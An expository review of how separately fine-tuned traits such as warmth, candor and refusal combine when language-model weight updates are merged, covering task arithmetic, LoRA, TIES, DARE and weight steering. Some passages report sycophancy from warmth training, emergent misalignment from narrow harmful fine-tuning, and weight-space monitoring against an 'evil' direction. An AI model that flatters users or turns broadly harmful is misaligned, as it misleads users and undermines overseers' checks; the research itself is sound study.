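# Whether separately trained dispositions combine predictably inside one model

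## What is combined, how, and what a prediction would be

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to give it a skill or manner it lacked. Much of this work now aims at dispositions, which are tendencies to behave a certain way across many prompts, such as warmth, flattery or refusal of harmful requests. Researchers mostly train and test dispositions one at a time, but products need several at once, and a model that gets two from separate training runs may not show both.

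Suppose the developer of a companion chatbot has two fine-tuned versions of the same model. One is warm, and the other candidly corrects users who state something false. The developer wants one model with both traits, and wants to know beforehand how it will behave.

Warmth and candor may be hard to combine. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on chatbot replies that they had rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the factual content. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on factual and medical questions, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Fine-tuning on the same conversations in a cold style did no comparable harm. Warmth training therefore works against candor even before a developer combines the two,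 and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a better training recipe could preserve both.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model computes its answers with weights, billions of numbers that sit mostly in large matrices, and fine-tuning alters them. Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones leaves the weight update, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the task vector:

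τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for all the starting weights together.

Many fine-tunes keep the update in a compressed form. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and their product BA has the same shape as W. For an input x the layer computes

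(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the update can use. A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, the rank Ibrahim and colleagues chose for their open-weight models, has 65,536. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W, so an adapter is a weight update like any other.

A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged. It is a fixed list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations each time the model runs. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts weight updates and steering vectors into one formula. A weight update ΔW adds ΔW·h to a layer's output, an amount that depends on the layer's input h, while a steering vector adds the same amount whatever the input.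 A rank-1 LoRA adapter comes close to steering. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that such an adapter adds one fixed direction with a strength that varies with the input.

The resemblance is limited, since *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. Steering vectors also have their own problems when combined. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that traits weaken and the text loses coherence as more vectors are added. Results on summed steering vectors are therefore probably only a hint about summed fine-tunes.

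### Three routes to one model

Merging adds up finished weight updates without further training. For the developer's two fine-tunes it gives

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ_warm + τ_candor)

where λ is a scaling factor that Ilharco and colleagues set by trying values on held-out data. Merging is cheap and needs none of the original training examples, but the fine-tunes should share a starting model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why. One can reorder the hidden units of a network, and the weights attached to them, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch will have their units in unrelated orders, so adding the weights mixes parts that do different jobs. A common starting model keeps the units lined up.

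The weight changes from two LoRA adapters should be added as B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the thin matrices before multiplying, as in (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), introduces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither training run produced.

Sequential training fine-tunes for warmth and then, from the result, for candor:

θ(sequential) = θ₀ + τ_warm + τ_candor|warm

The last term is the candor update produced by training that starts from the warm model. It generally differs from τ_candor because each training step depends on the current weights. Reversing the training order may produce yet another model.

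Joint training mixes the two data sets and fine-tunes once:

θ(joint) = θ₀ + τ_joint, where training picks τ_joint to reduce L_warm + L_candor

L_warm and L_candor are the model's errors on the two sets of examples. If a change makes the model warmer at the expense of candor, L_candor rises, and joint training works against the change. Merging has no such correction, because neither training run used the other's data.

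Only merging adds two existing updates together. In sequential and joint training, the parts being combined are data sets, and the natural comparison is with the effect of training the model on each data set alone.

Adding two weight updates does not guarantee that their effects on behavior add. Within a single matrix the effects add exactly, since (W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x equals Wx + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x for a given input x. But a language model stacks dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and a change in one layer's output changes the next layer's input. The two updates can therefore affect each other at many points before the model produces a sentence.

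### How researchers measure a disposition

Some researchers have the model rate questionnaire statements on a fixed scale. Others collect free answers and have a second language model, the judge, score each one for the trait. A third method is to count how often a behavior occurs across a fixed set of prompts. Studies often mix these methods. Ibrahim and colleagues measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. They asked each model the same questions with and without a sentence in which the user proposes a wrong answer, and measured how much errors rose when the sentence was included. A judge model marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human annotations of 470 outputs.

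On questionnaires, rounding alone can make two changes seem to interact when they don't. If a model's unrounded score on an item is 3.0 and two changes each raise it by 0.3, either change alone gives 3.3, which rounds to 3, so it seems to have no effect. Together they give 3.6, which rounds to 4. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found this problem while studying how models judge people of different identities on 82 questionnaire items. They built artificial data sets in which no two identities interacted. Their test should have detected an interaction in at most 5% of these data sets, but it detected one in 20% when answers were rounded.

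The measured rate of misalignment can also depend on how the judge assigns scores. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a judge score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. The judge used only about ten different values, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf instead relied mainly on a finer measure, which is how much probability the model gives to a harmful continuation compared with a harmless one.

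The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the prompts. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues that Nadaf cites, misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so a thousand answers to eight questions carry much less information than a thousand independent answers would. To subtract one model's score from another's, a researcher needs to use the same prompts and the same judge for both.

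### The additive prediction

The simplest forecast is that the combined model's behavior shifts by the sum of the shifts that each part causes alone. Write s₀ for the base model's scores and s₁ and s₂ for those of the two fine-tunes:

prediction = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₀)

The residual is the measured score of the combined model minus this prediction. With several scores, the residual is a vector, and its length measures the size of the prediction error. Rahul and colleagues use the same construction for identities, and one of their examples shows why the comparison has to be with the sum. A model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference person, and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, which puts her at a straight-line distance of 5 points from the reference, farther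 than either identity alone. An audit that flags every combination exceeding its parts would flag her, even though the two effects don't interact. Similarly, a merged model may differ more from the base than either fine-tune does only because their effects add.

Here is the developer's case with invented numbers, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Warmth | Agreement with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 20 |
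| Shift from the warmth adapter alone | +30 | +12 |
| Shift from the candor adapter alone | −10 | −15 |
| Additive prediction | 60 | 17 |
| Merged model, as measured | 52 | 25 |
| Residual | −8 | +8 |

The residual has length √(8² + 8²) = 11.3. The predicted effect, +20 and −3, has length 20.2. The ratio is 0.56, so the error is more than half the size of the predicted effect. The direction of the error matters more to the developer, who expected slightly less agreement with false claims than in the base model and got more.

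Interference occurs when one trained disposition weakens or distorts another. In the table, the merged model's warmth rises by 12 points, while the warmth adapter alone raises it by 30. Ten of the missing 18 points were predictable, because the candor adapter alone lowers warmth by 10, but the other 8 were not. A merged model can therefore lose much of a trait even when the additive prediction is exactly right, as it would have been here if warmth had risen by 20 points.

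A side effect is a change that none of the training data targeted, such as the 12 points of extra agreement that come with the warmth adapter. The prediction already includes that side effect because it shows up when the adapter runs alone. Side effects on behaviors that nobody measured are missing from the table, which is why Ilharco and colleagues also tested their edited models on control tasks that the edits were not meant to affect.

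This residual combines four measurements, so if their errors are independent and of equal size, its error on each scale is twice that of a single measurement. A rate of 20% on 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 4 points, so a residual built from four such rates has a standard error of about 8 points, which is as large as the gaps in the table. Using more prompts reduces this error, and so does giving all four models the same prompts. Because the residual's length can't be negative, noise alone always produces some residual, and researchers have to compare the length they measure with the length expected from noise.

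Whether changes add can also depend on the scale. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) computed weight updates from steering vectors, without training, and used them to suppress traits that a prompt elicited in Llama 3.1. The sycophancy score was 92.06 with no edit and 14.62 with the edit against sycophancy. An edit against hallucination, the invention of facts, lowered it to 50.57 as a side effect. Adding the two drops gives a forecast of about −27 for both edits together, but the scale stops at 0, and the measured score was 2.25.

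The floor causes most of this apparently bad failure of addition. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no floor. Treating the scores as percentages and adding the shifts in log-odds gives a forecast of about 1.5, quite close to the measurement. The conversion is rough, since a judge's average rating is not a probability. Still, a claim that two changes "add" or "fail to add" means little unless the scale is specified.

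Xu and colleagues varied the strength of LoRA adapters, other weight updates and steering vectors. They found that a model's preference for the target trait, even in log-odds, grew in proportion to strength only while the strength was small, and then leveled off. So if the developer merges adapters at λ = 0.5, the shifts to add are those measured with each adapter at half strength. Halving the shifts measured at full strength may give the wrong forecast.

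### Three meanings of "predictable"

In the strictest sense, a combination is predictable if it is additive, meaning that the shifts measured for each part alone add up to the shift measured for the combination, within noise. Perin and colleagues use a weaker standard, defining successful composition of two traits as an increase in both. A merged model could meet that standard while falling far short of the sum.

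Combinations that are not additive can still follow another rule. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied cues in prompts rather than fine-tunes, found that two cues together shifted the answers by 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts. If fine-tunes showed a similarly steady shortfall, a developer could predict their combined effect by reducing the sum by about a third. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) offers a more complex rule for merging. It calculates how one fine-tuned model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, then applies that response to the other model's task vector. This method accurately predicts nearby merges before they are built, but it requires a few unlabeled example inputs and access to the fine-tuned models.

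The remaining possibility is that only testing reveals the result. Combining the same parts in the same way may give the same model every time, but nobody can predict the result from the parts. Testing is manageable with two adapters, but ten adapters have 45 pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, so testing them all becomes impractical.

Researchers have three different expectations. Some expect separately trained changes to add, at least when the updates are modest and start from the same model. Others expect the updates to make conflicting changes to the same weights, which weakens or distorts each disposition unless a merging rule such as TIES reduces the conflict. A third view is that training one trait brings out a persona, a whole character the model could already act out, along with traits nobody trained. An example is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow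 bad data such as insecure code leads to broadly harmful behavior.

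## The view that separately trained changes add

The view that separately trained changes add has practical and mathematical support. Researchers have added and subtracted weight updates since 2022, and the edited models have often behaved as expected from the arithmetic. The mathematical argument is that fine-tuning usually changes a large model's weights only slightly, and most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short enough distance.

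### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues tried addition, subtraction and analogy on task vectors. Most of their tests used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight image-classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and then added the task vectors in pairs and all together. To put easy and hard tasks on one scale, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task alone. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy on average. The merge of all eight kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a model trained jointly on the eight data sets.

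For text, Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, an older language model, from a public site. Other people had fine-tuned these for tasks as different as summarizing news and judging film reviews. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance, and some merged models did better than the originals. This is a fairly demanding test because the researchers had no control over how the six models were trained.

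Subtracting a task vector should remove what fine-tuning added. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also tested subtraction on something closer to a disposition. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered it only to 1.8%. A random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. Subtraction had a smaller effect in the smallest GPT-2, where the share fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

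Analogies combine both operations. Suppose a developer has labeled Amazon reviews but only unlabeled Yelp reviews, and wants a model that can tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

A mid-sized T5 model built this way classified 93.0% of Yelp reviews correctly. The Amazon model alone managed 92.3% and a model trained on labeled Yelp reviews 93.4%, so there was little room for improvement. The results were more striking for images of kings, queens, men and women. By combining the task vectors for three of these categories, the researchers taught the largest CLIP model to recognize the fourth with 96 to 100% accuracy, although they had only 50 images per category.

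These results show that skills survive when separately trained updates are added together. They don't quite show that changes in behavior add, because a merged model can keep nearly all its accuracy while its outputs differ from the sum of those changes in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. The best scaling factor λ was also often between 0.3 and 0.5, so those merges used the updates at half strength or less.

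### Why updates might sum in the output

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. For a small update τ, a first-order expansion around the starting weights gives

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·J(x)

J(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight at θ₀. The product τ·J(x) multiplies each weight's change by that sensitivity and adds up the results. With two updates,

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ₁·J(x) + τ₂·J(x)

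The last two terms are the shifts that each fine-tune causes on its own, so this is the additive prediction. It applies to any input.

The expansion ignores curvature, meaning that the sensitivities themselves change as the weights move. If the matrix H records those changes, the next terms are

½ τ₁·Hτ₁ + ½ τ₂·Hτ₂ + τ₁·Hτ₂

Measuring each fine-tune alone already captures the terms with only τ₁ or only τ₂, and misses only the cross term τ₁·Hτ₂. A fine-tune can therefore be quite nonlinear by itself and still add well to another one. Halving both updates roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the cross term to a quarter.

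In a toy model, for example, the output is the product of two weights that both start at 1. One update raises the first weight by 0.1, and another raises the second by the same amount. Each update alone gives an output of 1.1, so adding the changes predicts 1.2, but applying both gives 1.21. If the updates are ten times larger, each alone gives 2, the additive prediction is 3, and the true result is 4.

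For skills, a developer usually wants more than a predictable sum. The digit update should leave traffic signs alone. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, derive the condition for this by writing out the first-order output twice on the inputs of task t, once with both updates and once with τ_t only. If the two outputs are to match, everything cancels except

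τ_j·J(x) = 0 for every input x of task t

Under this condition, the update for task j can change only combinations of weights that don't affect the output on task t's inputs. Ilharco and colleagues had already noticed that task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and guessed that this limits interference. The vectors were least perpendicular where tasks overlapped, as with two sets of digits. The condition above involves J(x) rather than the angle between two task vectors, but Liu and colleagues connect the two by arguing that J(x) for a typical input of task t points roughly along τ_t.

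### Weight disentanglement

The derivation assumes that fine-tuning stays within the range where the straight-line approximation holds. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this with CLIP and the same eight image tasks. They applied the ordinary task vectors to a first-order approximation of the network and compared its accuracy with the real network's. If the network were nearly linear, the two would perform about the same. With all eight vectors added, the smallest model reached 71.4% accuracy, while its linear version reached only 57.1%. For the largest model, the figures were 85.1% and 75.2%. The curved part of the network therefore contributes a lot to the success of merging, and linearity alone can't explain it.

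Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a different property, weight disentanglement. A model has it for a set of tasks if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) when x belongs to task t

and the output equals f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. Each update acts on its own inputs and nowhere else. On those inputs the output may respond to the update along any curve, so the definition doesn't require linearity. It does require that the tasks have no inputs in common.

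They measured how far a real model departs from this ideal by counting how often the merged model's prediction differed from the single fine-tune's. The error was small near the starting weights and grew once the scaling factors went above 1, which fits the experience that merges work best with smaller factors.

The ability to add separately trained changes seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained their smallest network from random weights on each of eight tasks. The resulting networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on their individual tasks, but adding all eight task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as no training. The networks started from the same weights, so mismatched hidden units are unlikely to explain the failure.

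Linearity still helps. When the researchers fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, so that the task vectors suited it, the eight-task merge reached 76.5% in the smallest model, about 5 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

*Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) complicates the derivation further. The starting weights are the natural place to expand the function, since they are the only point that all the fine-tunes share. The paper compares this choice with expanding at the model that receives the update. In image models, the test was to add a fifth of task B's vector to a model fine-tuned on task A and predict how A's outputs would move. The score was the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The expansion at the fine-tuned model scored 0.95, and the one at the starting weights scored 0.12.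 Fine-tuning had changed the direction of the relevant sensitivities within its first few dozen steps. In pilot tests on language models, the expansion at the starting weights did better than it had in image models, but still worse than the expansion at the fine-tuned model.

This counts against strict additivity, which assumes that an update has the same effect on a fine-tuned model as on the base model. The damage was slight in these image tests, where a fifth of another task's vector changed accuracy by about a quarter of a point on average. But a small effect is to be expected when B's update has little to do with A's images. The result is weaker evidence that interference would also be small between two updates meant to change the same answers.

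### Addition inside the network

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at activations as well as final outputs. They averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned on different tasks and found that the activations of the averaged model were close to the average of the two models' activations. With f⁽ˡ⁾ for the activations at layer l, cross-task linearity means that

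f⁽ˡ⁾(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) ≈ ½f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + ½f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂)

and likewise for other mixing proportions. Zhou and colleagues found this in several kinds of image network and in T5, for both the direction and the length of the activations.

Averaging is a form of task addition, since ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ equals θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂. If the relation also holds between each fine-tune and the starting model, a half-strength update moves the activations halfway, and substituting gives

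f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂) ≈ f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₀ + ½τ₁) + f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₀ + ½τ₂) − f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₀)

This extends the additive prediction to every layer. More pretraining made cross-task linearity more accurate, in line with the experiment on random weights. The amount of overlap between the two fine-tuning data sets made little difference.

Cosine similarity between whole activation vectors can be very high even when the changes don't add, because fine-tunes of one model share most of their activations. If the common part has length 10 and an update shifts it by 1, an error as large as the shift can still leave a cosine of 0.995. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by also reporting how similar the two fine-tunes are to each other.

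Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, avoids the problem by measuring the leftover directly. Zhu trained six LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on math, code, instruction following, safety, summarization and translation. For two adapters A and B, Zhu ran the same prompt through the base model, the model with A, the model with B and the merged model, and computed at each layer

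I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

where h stands for the activations. This is the residual from the additive prediction. Its length was between 1.5% and 14% of the length of the activations, and cross-task linearity held with cosines of 0.93 to 0.98.

Zhu also compared the merged model's next-word probabilities with the additive prediction. The gap, measured as a divergence, was about 5% of the adapters' own effect for one pair of tasks and 10% for another. Divergence between probability distributions grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so these percentages understate the errors, which are more like a quarter to a third of the effect. When the prompts used an instruction template, the residual grew 111-fold from merges of two tasks to merges of six.

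Zhu's next experiment probably supports the additive view more than the size of the residual does. Some merged models had collapsed, losing most of their ability. Zhu erased the residual from their activations, which put each model in the state that exact addition would have produced. The scores didn't recover, so the collapse came from the updates' separate effects, and a developer could have foreseen it by adding those effects together.

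### Training updates to add

Some recent work treats additivity as something a developer can train for. Liu and colleagues start from an ideal in which different tasks rely on different features of the network. Fine-tuning on task j then changes only the weights that produce j's features, which don't affect the output on inputs from another task t. Under the first-order approximation, this guarantees zero interference. They acknowledge that real tasks share features, so the ideal rarely holds.

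Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning objective for each layer's update ΔW:

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is now the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to each other and have length 1. It needs no data from the other tasks, which is important for merging, where the fine-tunes may come from different people. In practice it also brought the task vectors of different tasks closer to right angles.

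OrthoReg raised the accuracy of the eight-task merge in the largest CLIP model from 84.07% to 88.23%. It also raised the share of single-task accuracy that the merge kept from 89.19% to 100.08%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference. But dividing accuracy by the share kept implies that the single-task models averaged about 94% without OrthoReg and 88% with it. If so, OrthoReg made the single-task models less accurate, and part of the rise in the share comes from comparing the merge with those weaker models. The merged model's 4-point gain in accuracy does not depend on that comparison.

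Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, try to get the benefits of linear fine-tuning without its drawbacks. They fine-tune a linearized model, then train an ordinary network to reproduce its internal activations. The resulting task vectors combine better in vision and language, and the final model needs no extra compute to run.

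### From skills to dispositions

Classifying traffic signs is a long way from being warm or candid. The best case for adding dispositions comes from contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger developed in 2025. Their method starts with a set of simple questions. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model to answer with a given trait, such as sycophancy. A second system prompt asks for the opposite. Fierro and Roger remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA. The difference between the two copies is the direction for the trait:

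w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

The subtraction is meant to isolate the trait, because any fine-tune on such data also changes things like answer length and format. If the two updates are τ₊ = c + s and τ₋ = c − s, where c is what they have in common and s is the trait, then subtracting them cancels c and leaves w = 2s. This assumes that the changes add. A developer can then strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of w to the model, or to another fine-tune of it, and weaken the trait by subtracting it.

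Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering, using steering vectors built from the same kind of contrast. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed substantially from the training questions. It could change an answer's tone, but weight steering was better at changing the content. Fierro and Roger also fine-tuned a model on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggests the right answer, so the model could learn to agree, and then tested it on problems where the user is always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction reduced the damage and worked better than activation steering.

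To test misalignment, they steered models toward an "evil" character and asked multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. Weight steering carried over to these questions better than activation steering did. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, results depended heavily on the exact format, and activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

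*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* offers one possible reason for such differences. A block in a language model adds a computed term F(x) to its input x and outputs the sum, x + F(x). Fine-tuning changes only F, while a steering vector applied after the block shifts the whole sum.

The experiment closest to a developer's problem combined a disposition with a skill. Fierro and Roger fine-tuned a model on grade-school math problems, which it should always answer, and wanted it to keep refusing harmful requests. They built a refusal direction using only blatantly harmful examples, then tested the model on harmful questions written in the style of math problems. Adding the direction to the model's weights worked, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the math training also worked surprisingly well.

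Fierro and Roger describe their tasks as simple and controlled. They tested one method of activation steering among several, and they checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports side effects in a comparison of weight steering with a method that edits only the part of the network most involved in refusal. When both methods were tuned so that models refused harmful requests equally often, the weight-steered models almost always refused more harmless ones. The refusal direction apparently also included a general tendency to refuse. The developers of the rival method ran this comparison and trained their own version of weight steering, so the results may not show weight steering at its best.

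Directions in weight space can also be used for monitoring. Fierro and Roger fine-tuned models on either data known to cause emergent misalignment or harmless control data, then computed the cosine similarity between each weight update and the "evil" direction. With a few odd exceptions, updates from the harmful data were more similar to that direction than updates from the control data. The check doesn't require an example of the model misbehaving, so it could help when nobody knows which prompt would trigger the misbehavior. The result also fits the additive view, in which an update can be partly a skill and partly a measurable amount of some trait.

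The method is still crude. A developer can't work out what to do from a single similarity score, and the "evil" direction may capture only the kinds of misalignment people already recognize. The method would also miss a model whose harmful behavior comes from reasoning at run time and leaves no corresponding trace in the weights.

### Separate inputs and shared ones

Most of the evidence for addition concerns skills that apply to different inputs. If one update is trained on road signs and another on satellite images, the two rarely need to produce a joint answer. But dispositions such as warmth and candor both apply when a user states something false, and they affect the same sentences of the reply.

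Weight disentanglement can't describe this case because its definition assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common. If warmth covers every prompt, then a candor update that has no effect on warmth's inputs has no effect on any prompt.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, point out that earlier experiments mostly covered tasks with nearly perpendicular task vectors, and they tested what happens when the vectors aren't. Their models had to decide whether a colored digit was odd or even. In one pair of data sets, color was linked to odd or even in the same way, and merging lowered accuracy on the two tasks by 0 and 3 percentage points. In another pair, color was a clue in only one data set, and merging lowered accuracy by 3 and 6 points. In a contradictory pair, the color that suggested "odd" in one data set suggested "even" in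 the other, and the merged model reached only 79.5% and 62.5%, 17 and 34 points below the specialists. Li and colleagues also proved, for a single-layer transformer, that addition works when tasks are unrelated or aligned, but the proof doesn't extend to contradictory tasks.

Defenders of the additive view have a good answer to part of this objection. The derivation of the sum requires a small cross term, not separate inputs, and the cross term can be small even when both updates act on every prompt. Separate inputs prevent side effects, but the additive prediction already accounts for any that occur.

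On this view, the colored digits may even be an example of two updates adding successfully. One update raises the score for "odd" when the digit is red, and the other lowers it. If the two add, they partly cancel, and accuracy falls on both tasks. Li and colleagues measured accuracy rather than the residual, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

Cross-task linearity offers more direct support, because Zhou and colleagues measured it on the inputs of both tasks. Their finding that similarity between tasks hardly matters also supports the view. However, they varied similarity by swapping examples between data sets, and never tested two models trained for opposite behavior on the same input. Zhu's adapters included one for safety, which is a disposition in the relevant sense, and the code and safety adapters were a main test case.

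The steering experiments show that a disposition can behave like a vector. Adding it strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and the effect carries over to a model with other training. But Fierro and Roger mostly moved one disposition at a time and checked whether behavior shifted in the intended direction, which is a weaker test than checking whether the effects of several dispositions add. Work that merges several dispositions at once tests this more directly. Examples include rewarded soups, which average models trained on different rewards, and personality vectors, which add weight updates for character traits.

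## The view that separately trained changes interfere

Warmth training and candor training change the same matrices, but each is done without accounting for the other. If warmth training raises a weight and candor training lowers it, the merged weight ends up in between, where it may not work well for either trait. On the interference view, this happens often enough that a merged model loses much of what the separate models learned, so developers need merging rules that limit the loss.

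*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traces the damage to two causes. Updates can change the same weight in opposite directions, and most entries in an update contribute little. Keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector and setting the rest to zero hardly changed average performance over eleven tasks. But the small entries still weaken the large ones when updates are averaged. If one model changes a weight by 0.6 and another, for which that weight matters little, changes it by 0.05, the average change is only 0.325.

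Sign conflicts remained after this trimming. They occurred even when only two models were compared, and became more common with each model added. They also occurred between models fine-tuned for the same task, so opposite signs don't prove that two fine-tunes change behavior in opposite directions.

This is consistent with the finding that task vectors are nearly perpendicular, because two perpendicular updates can change all the same weights if their agreements and disagreements in sign balance out.

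Two opposed updates can weaken each other by exactly the amount the additive view predicts, so a sign conflict alone doesn't contradict that view. The two views conflict only when the merged model's behavior differs from the sum of the separate effects.

### TIES on four weights

TIES, short for trim, elect sign and merge, handles each weight separately. Suppose A and B are updates to the same four weights.

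| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Update B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Plain sum | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B after trimming | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | + |
| TIES result | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Trimming sets the entries of each update that are smallest in magnitude to zero. Here it zeroes one entry in each update, while the standard recipe zeroes 80%. TIES then adds the trimmed values for each weight and takes the sign of the total. For the first weight, the total is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the sign is positive. Finally, TIES averages the entries that have that sign, ignoring zeros. For the first weight, only A's 0.9 has the right sign. For the second, both entries do, and their average is −0.45. The developer multiplies the result by a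 scaling factor λ and adds it to the starting weights.

TIES keeps A's change to the first weight and discards B's. B's training lowered that weight by 0.6, but the merge raises it by 0.9, which is even farther from what B needs than the plain sum. B's trained behavior will survive only if its other large entries, most of which the merge keeps, are enough without this one. The second weight shows another problem with plain sums. If both fine-tunes lowered it for the same reason, a change of about −0.45 would be enough for either, and the plain sum of −0.9 overshoots.

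In T5-large, a language model, the separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8% on their tasks, compared with 73.3% for task arithmetic with a tuned λ and 76.9% for TIES. In a small image model, the separate models averaged 90.5%, task arithmetic 70.1% and TIES 73.6%. TIES therefore recovered less than a quarter of what task arithmetic lost in T5-large, and about a sixth in the image model. Either redundant entries and sign conflicts cause only a small part of the loss, or TIES corrects them poorly. TIES also depends on tuning. With fixed settings, it scored 69.7% in the smaller T5-base, below task arithmetic's 73.2%.

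### DARE drops entries at random

DARE (drop and rescale) thins out each update before merging. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability p and divide the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, an entry of 0.9 becomes either 0 or 1.8, so it is still 0.9 on average. A layer's output adds up many entries δ multiplied by inputs x, and the average of that sum doesn't change either:

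Σ [p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p)] x = Σ δx

Any single draw will deviate from the average. At a drop rate of p, the standard deviation of an entry is |δ|√(p/(1 − p)), which is 3|δ| at p = 0.9 and about 10|δ| at p = 0.99. If the entries are small, these errors mostly cancel out over the thousands of terms in a layer. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of a fine-tuning update, and 99% in the largest models, with little loss. Most entries in those updates were within 0.002 of zero. DARE no longer worked on updates from continued pretraining, which changed weights by around 0.03. Rescaling is also essential, since dropping even 30 or 40% of the entries without it noticeably hurt performance.

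When DARE randomly drops 90% of the changes in each of two updates, the updates overlap on only about 1% of weights, so Yu and colleagues expected it to reduce interference. They used it to merge models for following instructions, math and code, and one merge beat the math specialist by about 3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. But they also found that simple averaging gave satisfactory results for these models.

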